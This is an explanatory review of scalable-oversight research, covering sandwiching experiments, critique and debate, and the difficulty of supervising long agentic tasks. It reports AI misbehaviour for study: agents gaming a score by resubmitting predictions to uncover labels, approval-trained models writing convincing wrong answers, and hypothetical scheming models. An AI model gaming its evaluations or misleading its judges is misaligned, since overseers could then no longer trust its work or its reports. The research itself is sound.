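# Extending oversight experiments to open-ended, long-horizon and agentic tasks

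## Sandwiching experiments and their start with multiple-choice questions

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Supervision includes accepting or rejecting an answer, grading a report, and giving feedback used to train a model, all of which require telling good work from bad. The *overseer* is the person or weaker AI system that makes this judgment, and an *oversight method* is a procedure meant to help the overseer judge better. Oversight experiments measure how well overseers judge with and without such help.

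This is hard to measure. Suppose a person with no medical training asks a model about a rash, questions it for ten minutes and concludes that the advice is sound. To tell whether the person judged well, someone has to know whether the advice was in fact sound. The overseer doesn't know, and the model's answers can't settle the matter because its reliability is in doubt. The experimenters need a *reference verdict*, a judgement from another source that they treat as true when they score the overseer. With an AI that outperformed every human expert, they would have no obvious source for one. But they can rehearse the situation sooner by picking overseers who are less capable than the model in the subject while other people are still more capable.

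### A model between two groups of people

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned that idea into an experimental design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She started from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know when they had.

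The proposal was to "sandwich" the model between a group less capable than it at some task and a group more capable, and to look for ways to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgements. The non-experts understand the task's purpose but can't reliably do or check it unaided. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs but doesn't reliably use it for the person asking. The experts can judge the work properly, and their judgements are used only to measure success.

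In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program would train a model to write short functions. In others, people who know very little economics or physics would train one to answer long questions in those fields, and people who speak only one language, perhaps with a dictionary, would train one to translate between English and French. In each case, experts would first train a version of the model to set a standard, and the non-experts would then try to match it using their own process. They might split the problem among many people, or use other models to explain technical terms and summarise papers.

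The experts have to stay out of that second stage. In a comment under the post, Cotra agreed that they should be completely absent from the non-experts' training process, including its data, and regretted not having stressed this more. The experiment stands in for a future in which no expert is available, so any hint from the experts makes the task easier than it would be in that future.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues later described the procedure as two loops in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the inner loop, the non-experts try and revise a method until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts examine the result only after the non-experts stop, and compare it with what the model does under the experts' own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and begin again. The stopping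 rule matters because non-experts who stop too early, satisfied with bad work, have failed in exactly the way that oversight researchers worry about, and they can't see it.

One commenter under Cotra's post doubted that the proposal would yield much, and compared the sandwich to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but knows little law, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. The problem is to get them to write as good a contract as an owner with legal training would. People have faced this problem for centuries, and the commenter saw no good solution in practice. Another concern in the discussion was that a model will learn to produce work that looks good to its judges but isn't, which Cotra agreed was a major thing to watch for. Both points are about how hard the problem is, not whether to measure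 it, and the second is a fairly strong reason for having experts judge the results at the end.

Cotra particularly wanted case studies of *fuzzy* tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries, stories or working code, where nobody can write down a simple formula for success. A *crisp* task has clear success criteria on which experts agree. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any human, but it made a poor case study because the rules of Go determine who won. The first experiment built on the proposal nonetheless used crisp tasks.

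### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to show that a sandwiching experiment was possible with the models of 2022. They relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

They drew their questions from two collections. One is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It contains 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, many of them from practice exams. Crowd workers without special training answered 34.5% correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

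The other collection, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and write four-option questions about them. Other people then read each text in full and answered the questions. The researchers kept a question only if most of these readers found it clear and a majority chose the same option. Any fluent, educated reader with half an hour can do well on QuALITY, so it has no natural non-experts. Bowman and colleagues created some by giving participants only five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested the same approach.

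The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each question set. They worked in a window that showed a chat pane beside the question. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. It received the question only if the participant typed it in, although for QuALITY it was given the full story. Participants could ask it anything, and they could press a reset button that cleared the conversation, so they could ask the same question again and compare the replies. They then chose an option and stated how confident they were. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

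The researchers also tested the model alone, both by asking it directly and by using a stronger procedure in which it wrote 20 chains of reasoning and a scoring model picked the best one. The table gives the share of correct answers. In the rows marked "combined", the researchers merged four participants' answers into one by a confidence-weighted vote.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
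| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, a person alone and the model alone scored the same, and a person using the model scored 18 points higher than either. Participants did this largely by cross-examining the model. They came to trust it on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between to check whether the replies were consistent. With the QuALITY stories, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the text for it.

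A score of 78% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 12-point lead over the best model result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. But four people per task are weak evidence about people in general, and the researchers chose those four after seeing the results. They dropped the best participant from each group, one with an unaided score of 84% on MMLU and the other with 89% on QuALITY, because sandwiching requires non-experts. The reasoning is sound, but it also removes the participants the model was least likely to help. A later reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the gain came from participants knowing things that the model did not.

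The experiment represented expert performance with only two accuracy figures. For QuALITY, the 93.5% came from new readers who answered 367 of the questions with no time limit. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find them and made an educated guess where they could not. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people with a model beat people without one, but a much less reliable measure of how far people with a model fell short of experts.

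Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, whereas in the full design they would have had to judge for themselves whether their approach worked. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. More troubling, access to the model raised their confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. The combined answer reached 99% confidence, the highest the system allowed, on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers were therefore held with near-certainty, so a group of overseers in that position would have approved most of its own mistakes. Bowman and colleagues drew the same lesson in milder terms and did not recommend the method for high-stakes use.

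The experiment's design has lasted, but its results are out of date as a measure of what people and AI can do together. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (early 2024) describes a reading system, built on the model PaLM 2-L, that answered about 87% of 2,086 QuALITY questions with no human help. That is level with the best result of the four people and their assistant in 2022, though the system didn't have their five-minute limit. Models have improved a great deal since.

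### Work without an answer key

Talking to the model is the simplest oversight method. In *critique*, a model lists the faults it finds in a piece of work, and the overseer reads the list before judging it. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks a winner, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. *AI-assisted review* is a looser term for an overseer inspecting the work with help from a model, which may explain passages, run checks or point to parts that need a closer look.

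Researchers can compare any of these on multiple-choice questions, but much of the work people now give AI is very different. Many systems operate as *agents*, which are models that act in a loop. An agent runs a command, edits a file or searches the web, reads the result, and chooses the next action, often for hours. An *episode* is one complete run on one task, including all the actions, the tool results and the final product. In software, the product is often a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project. A *maintainer*, a developer responsible for that project, merges the change, sends it back or rejects it. Such tasks are *open-ended*, meaning that many different results would be acceptable and nobody has a complete list of them.

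Sandwiching can be adapted to open-ended, long-horizon tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask a model in plain language to build a website. As models work alone for longer, users become unable to check their output efficiently, which the paper calls a "verification gap". Before the model builds anything, their method asks the user small questions, mostly choices and rankings, and compiles the answers into a requirements document. For most of their results, they scored that document rather than the website, because reviewing a large codebase takes expertise and because bugs in the code are hard to separate from misunderstandings of the request.

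The score was the share of separate requirements in a hidden target document that the new document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, it rose from 0.503 after free conversation to 0.670 after the structured questions, over 37 test cases. In these runs, one model played the non-expert user and another did the scoring in place of experts. Zhou and colleagues checked both models against people, and the result is only as reliable as those checks. Language models also wrote the target documents, working from real websites.

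Experiments on reports, code changes or hours of agent activity need something to replace the answer key used in the first experiment. For when no expert is better than the model, Cotra suggested running the sandwiching experiment with the best available assistance for both experts and non-experts, or building tools to inspect why the model behaves as it does. Another suggestion was to judge the work in hindsight, for example by checking a year later which stocks went up. Cotra was wary of depending on hindsight for long, since a strong enough system could tamper with the instruments that record the outcome.

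Researchers have since tried several replacements. Some researchers plant defects in summaries or code and count how many an overseer finds. Others take the verdict from expert panels, which are only as reliable as the experts' agreement with one another, or from maintainers deciding whether to merge an agent's code. Merged code can also be judged in hindsight by its later history, and some test environments for agents have a known true outcome built in. Other experiments remove details from an instruction to see how the agent handles the gap. Where experts cost too much, researchers use rubrics (written lists of scoring criteria) and AI graders (models that issue the verdicts). The time overseers need restricts all of these designs, because an overseer who spends two hours on each verdict will not deliver many.

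## What fixed answer options do for an experiment

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, every question came with four options and a key that marked one of them as correct. The obvious problem with extending the experiment to a report or a day of agent activity is that these have no key. But the options also made the experiment easier, in ways that are simplest to see by taking one problem and removing its options.

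### One statistical problem in three forms

The problem comes from a 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. Each row of the data pairs one player with one referee, so the same referee appears in many rows.

A question writer could turn part of this into a four-option question by asking which change accounts for the same referee appearing in many rows when estimating how uncertain the result is. The correct answer is to cluster the standard errors by referee, which treats rows with the same referee as related evidence. The three wrong options are to use a one-sided test, to rescale the skin-tone ratings, and to report a 99% interval instead of a 95% one.

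An AI asked for a memo gets summary tables and writes two pages on whether the data show bias. An agent gets the raw files and a one-paragraph request, and several hours later returns a cleaned dataset, a script and a report.

| | Four-option question | Analysis memo | Agent's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | The option in the key | Any memo with defensible methods and a conclusion that fits them | Any defensible series of choices, with working code and a faithful report |
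| What guessing scores | 25% | No fixed figure; it depends on how many memos are sound | No fixed figure; sound episodes get rarer as the work gets longer |
| How the overseer records a verdict | One letter, which a computer compares with the key | A grade or an accept/reject decision, with reasons, for comparison with an expert's | The same, plus the place of each fault in the data, code or report |
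| What the overseer must do | Pick one of four | Read it all, check the claims, notice omissions | Decide which files to open, check the report against them, notice omissions in either |

Defensible analyses of the same data can reach different conclusions. Of the 29 teams, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on this dataset and two others. Each agent was given the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and had an hour to clean the data, choose variables and fit a model. Another AI then audited the full record of each run and rejected those that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or had other clear failings. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed, and their conclusions still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a dataset about television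 news and political views, even the direction of the estimated effect varied.

Part of that spread was deliberate, because some agents were told to look for supporting evidence and others were told that the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor was itself a model, so it probably passed some flawed runs. Even so, the results suggest that an experimenter can't replace the answer key by simply writing down "biased" or "not biased" and marking the overseer against it. An overseer can be right to approve two analyses that contradict each other, and it should still reject a flawed analysis whose conclusion happens to be true.

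### What the options contribute

An answer key sets the correct answer before the AI does any work, whereas an expert usually grades a memo afterwards, reading the same persuasive prose as the overseer. This advantage comes from the key and doesn't strictly require answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes tests in which a model writes a short answer in its own words and another model compares it with a reference answer. This works for a short answer like "cluster by referee" but not for a two-page memo, because a good memo may look nothing like the reference.

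Fixed answer options supply a chance baseline. On a four-option question, a score of 25% means the overseer has contributed nothing, and any other score can be compared with that figure. Accept-or-reject verdicts have no such baseline. Suppose 80 of 100 memos are sound. An overseer who approves everything scores 80% but catches none of the 20 faulty memos. A more careful overseer who catches 15 of the 20, but wrongly rejects 16 of the 80 sound memos, scores only 79%. The experimenter therefore has to report separately how often overseers accept faulty work and how often they reject sound work, along with how much of each kind they saw.

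Scoring is also instant, and verdicts are easy to combine. Bowman and colleagues could merge four people's answers by vote because everyone chose from the same four letters. There is no equally simple way to combine four written reviews of a memo.

Debate depends on fixed answer options more than the other oversight methods do. The experimenter assigns the correct option to one copy of the model and a wrong option to another, then checks whether the judge picks the correct side. The copy with the wrong option has to defend something false, which is the behaviour under study. A memo has no ready-made wrong answer to assign. One copy could argue that the memo is sound and the other that it isn't, but almost any memo has some real weakness, so the critic can usually say something true. The judge must then decide whether the weakness matters, which is harder than the question the debate was meant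 to settle. Alternatively, the experimenter can write a faulty version of the memo, but must then plan the fault in advance.

Finally, fixed options let overseers choose between answers instead of judging one on its own. *Answer Matching* summarizes a long-running criticism from educational testing, that multiple-choice questions mainly measure the ability to rank or validate given answers and leave room for shortcuts. The criticism is about test-takers, but it also applies to overseers, who know that one of the four options is right and can eliminate the others or question the AI about each in turn. A person reading a single memo has no guarantee that it is right and nothing to compare it with.

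The red-card question gives away even more, because it mentions the repeated referees. An overseer who would immediately pick clustering from the list might still approve a well-written memo that omits it, because without the options they have to notice the omission themselves.

Reports often omit analytic decisions or describe them unclearly. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract every analytic decision from the code of 204 of the agents' red-card analyses and 19 of the original human ones, then looked for the same decisions in the written reports. The AI reports revealed about 64% of them and the human reports about 53%. Some 7 to 9% were "silent", which means they were in the code but never stated in the report. The rest of the gap presumably comes from descriptions too vague to identify the choice. Even an expert overseer can't object to a silent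 decision if they read only the report.

### Why length matters

A four-option question contains one decision. Balaji and colleagues found 3,946 decisions in their 223 analyses, or about 18 each, although the agents had at most an hour. Many were trivial, but a job that takes several hours could easily involve 50 that affect the result.

Suppose an agent gets each of the 50 decisions wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so about 64% of episodes contain at least one error. With 10 decisions the figure would be 18%, and with 200 it would be 98%. For only 10% of 50-decision episodes to contain an error, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.2% per decision, roughly a tenth of the original rate.

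Now suppose a reviewer has time to inspect 10 of the 50 decisions, chosen at random, and recognises any fault on sight. If the episode contains a single fault, the reviewer has a one in five chance of finding it. If the reviewer finds no faults, the probability that the episode is faulty falls only from 64% to 55%, because the other 40 decisions could still contain one.

A good reviewer will do better than this, because real reviewers don't inspect at random. In the red-card analyses, the method of estimating standard errors accounted for nearly three times as much of the variation in the verdict as the next most influential choice. A reviewer who knew that would check the standard errors first. But Balaji and colleagues learned it by comparing 204 analyses of the same data, and the overseer of a new task typically has only one analysis.

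The independence assumption can also fail in ways that make faults easier or harder to find. If one misunderstanding at the start spoils everything that follows, faults are concentrated in fewer episodes and are easier to find there. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it meets a certain kind of data, two runs will agree perfectly and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. This second kind of dependence is much worse for an overseer, and it is central to the most developed argument about why open-ended work is hard to supervise.

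### Fuzzy tasks and shared errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, which is to have AI agents do more and more of the safety research. They argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

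They start from the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, as Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, draws it. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, few people could write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can recognise one. The worrying cases are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

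Adding reviewers reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If three people are each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. But an expert panel whose members share a blind spot will return the wrong reference verdict and still appear confident. Researchers can measure how often experts agree, but high agreement doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

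Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They had decades to correct this mistake, but a company that relies on an overconfident safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

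Training can make such errors harder to find. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the faults that reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. A fault left among the 50 decisions would then tend to look fine even to a reviewer who opened the right file. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model that it is being tested.

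Their other main argument is about combining evidence. An agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. As an illustration, say a reader starts at even odds, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the probability of scheming drops to about 0.1%.

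But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would be as likely as a safe one to produce these results. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers built on the same assumption would hardly change that. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake is in how someone combined them.

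The same thing can happen within a single episode. An agent that drops the wrong rows from the red-card data and then runs ten robustness checks on the remaining rows may get ten reassuring results. An overseer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

### Splitting the work into checkable parts

People who supervise large projects rarely judge them whole, and many big tasks split into parts that someone can check. Tests show whether a script runs, a second script can recompute every number in a report, and a simple query shows how many rows the agent dropped. If checks like these remove every fault from 40 of the 50 decisions, the share of faulty episodes falls from 64% to 18%, and a reviewer with time for ten inspections can look at all of the remaining 10 decisions.

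This is a large gain, and it makes the first calculation too pessimistic for much ordinary software and data work. It assumes that the last ten decisions are no more likely to be wrong than the others. If they are the judgement calls, and the agent gets each wrong 10% of the time, 65% of episodes contain a fault before the reviewer starts. The reviewer knows where to look, but these faults are also the hardest to recognise.

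Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they doubt that it is enough for safety research. Some parts stay fuzzy, such as deciding how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about a different model. Someone also has to combine the verdicts, and according to the paper, existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to do this when the uncertainties are correlated.

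The list of parts may also be incomplete. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into fixed categories, 21 of them for the red-card data, and about a third of 1,120 extracted items fitted none. But most choices in a long piece of work probably don't matter much. Balaji and colleagues grouped the decisions into 317 questions that an analyst might face, and only 17 were both common and seriously contested. An overseer who could identify those 17 would have a manageable job, though a rare choice could still change the conclusion.

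Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more optimistic about research by AI agents. He thinks researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, and that elsewhere they could write a rubric, let the agents optimise against it, and refine it until it becomes hard to game. They could also have the agents replicate the most interesting results many times. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also sees reason for hope, because much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. However, he thinks some forms of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

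Replication protects well against random errors but only weakly against shared ones, at least when copies of the same model do the replicating. Leike writes that his team hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its oversight research on them for a good part of 2025.

### Research problems with a score

Anthropic has since run two projects that show what agents can do when a research problem comes with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

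The researchers chose this problem because it was "outcome-gradable". The agents' research was open-ended, but it was scored on a task with two answer options, such as predicting which of two chat replies people preferred. Having two options was convenient, as usual, but it also created a weakness. Some agents worked out that they could find a correct label by submitting the same predictions twice with that label changed and seeing which version scored higher. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging. The researchers predicted none of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries.

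The best method also worked on two new datasets, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise. They suspected that their simple set-up was the cause, which is plausible because they tested only one idea.

In the later, broader project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, all of which public benchmarks already measured. The top-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is better evidence than a high score on the original benchmarks, because a trick that works on one benchmark often fails on another. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods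 (2.4%) as cheating, and none of those became a reported result.

Even here, someone had to decide what to measure and how strictly to judge it. The project rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, although instruction-following scores fell with every one, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. With only 200 test items, drops of that size didn't count as significant.

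Both projects support Leike's view that people can turn some safety research into crisp problems and automate it. They provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because the researchers deliberately avoided them. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing problems where they could use a benchmark to judge whether a fix works, and they warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the April project, calls its problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and says most alignment problems are much less neat. It also suggests that the bottleneck may move from having ideas to evaluating them, which would make the overseer's job more important.

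To study that job directly, experimenters need fuzzy tasks whose true answers they know. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is work that domain experts can judge easily and non-experts can't, as in the sandwiching design. The other is research completed after a model's training data ends, so the experimenters know the result but the model doesn't. Expert-judged tasks work only if the experts judge better than the overseers and don't share their blind spots. Completed research avoids that problem to the extent that later work has confirmed the result.

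## Experiments with people overseeing AI answers, summaries and code

OpenAI ran the earliest experiments on helping people judge longer AI work, before the multiple-choice experiment by Bowman and colleagues. The first task, summarising a book, is easy to describe but very slow to check.

### Helping people find faults

To judge a summary of a book properly, a person has to read the book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example as their own method, which doesn't require people to read the whole book. A simple program cuts the book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one. The model then summarises batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary remains. At each level, people write sample summaries or choose the better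 of two, working from the same text as the model.

The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. More often they left out important details or missed the broader context. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with his school years in Hawaii and covers his marriage and his time in the Senate, while the best one from the fully trained model begins with his election as president. People supervising the upper levels would have struggled to notice such gaps, because they never see events that the model left out at a lower level. Splitting the task made supervision practical, but the 5% figure measures the quality of the summaries and doesn't show how well people judged them.

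Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured what flaws overseers could find in summaries. Paid data labellers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed everything wrong with it. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques written by a model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six labellers worked on each question, one for each type of summary with critiques and one for each type without. They had no time limit.

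Labellers with critiques listed about 50% more faults. This is weak evidence by itself, since they could copy the model's complaints and edited only 15% of the ones they used. The planted flaws provide a better test because the person who planted each one could check whether others had found it. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. The people who planted the flaws also judged whether the other criticisms were valid, and accepted 71% of those made with critiques and 73% of those made without. The critiques therefore seem to have led labellers to more real faults without making them much more likely to accept invalid criticisms. Even with critiques and unlimited time, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

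OpenAI then tried the same idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review Python code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

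The reference verdicts came from two sets of known bugs. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into working answers and wrote an explanation of each bug. They were asked to make the bugs hard enough that an AI critic missed them in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, from cases where a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

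CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written which review, preferred the model's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The lower figure makes sense, because a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. Neither set contains the bugs that matter most for oversight, which are the ones that a model makes naturally and people overlook. The inserted set has only human imitations of them.

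McAleese and colleagues also tested people working with the critic. Contractors received a review prefilled with the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These joint reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs, but more than reviews by people working alone. Contractors mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones, so they helped largely by filtering out false alarms.

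A further test used answers of many kinds that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed there was a problem in such an answer, a person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but that selection is useful in itself.

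These results all come from counting faults or comparing reviews. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report an experiment on whether critiques lead people to the right verdict. They took hard problems from programming competitions and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference to their accuracy.

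The researchers suspected that the contest was unfair to the critic. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled with, but had given the critic only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version. Both explanations are plausible, and today's models would probably do much better. But this experiment comes closer than anything else in the paper to the question that oversight research needs to answer, and its result was negative. Overseers benefit from a longer list of bugs only if they can tell which ones are real and serious.

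The code was also short. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and none involved multiple files or a larger project.

### Work trained to win approval

Planted flaws stay the same however many people look for them, but training a model on people's verdicts can make its own flaws harder to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. An experiment from 2024 provides some direct evidence of this effect.

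*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged the outputs of small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly.

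One task used stories from QuALITY, with each question cut down to two answer options. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it, and 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The reference verdict came from the answer key for the stories and from a full set of tests for the programs, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

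People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but accuracy barely improved. The table shows how often judges approved wrong outputs and how often their verdicts were wrong overall. The researchers trained one version of the story model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
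|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Random guessing would get half of the story questions wrong, so the judges in the top row ended up worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors weren't due to a lack of effort.

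The judges' comments suggest that the trained story model defended wrong answers more consistently than the untrained one, which often contradicted itself and sometimes started with one option and ended with the other. The trained model's invented or selectively quoted evidence was also more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges apparently gave up trying to follow the logic and relied on their own three to five tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of these. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program, whose failure was easy to spot, passed 58%.

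These figures may not be typical. Judges had only three minutes for a story that takes at least 15 to read. The experiment's design also partly explains the programming result. Judges in a pilot wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In effect, they trained it against a copy of the judges' method. But the chat preferences contained no information about how the judges would check answers, and approval of wrong answers rose by just as much. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval and not from reinforcement learning itself.

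Earlier researchers built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify, almost perfectly, code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. An improved version did little better than chance on the incorrect programs from the approval-trained model. An oversight method that finds faults planted by experimenters may likewise miss faults that develop during training, so it should be tested on both kinds.

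### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Many debate experiments assign the model the wrong answer half the time. An overseer who always believes it then scores 50%, and almost any sensible method looks better. In real use, a model is right far more often than that, and the overseer knows it. Recchia and colleagues recreated this situation by telling participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. In both of their studies, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who always accepted its answers would score 75%. The questions had two options, although participants worked with conversations and long written answers.

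In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The instructions included the cross-examination tips that Bowman's participants had found useful. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 achieved on its own.

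The conversations helped on questions the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, but did harm on questions it had answered correctly. Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, and they got 72 of these right. Based on their overall score, they also got about 82% of the other 576 questions right. Compared with accepting every answer, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103.

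Only 40 of the 72 cases were successful oversight, in which people noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together. Those 40 make up about a fifth of the model's errors. In another 20 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge or no useful information at all.

Whether 72 gains justify 103 losses depends on how much each one matters. A hospital might be willing to reject some good advice to catch bad advice. But the balance gets worse as models improve. If a model were right 95% of the time and people overruled its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would score about 80%, 15 points below the model alone. In practice, people would probably trust such a model more, so they would overrule fewer right answers but also catch a smaller share of its errors.

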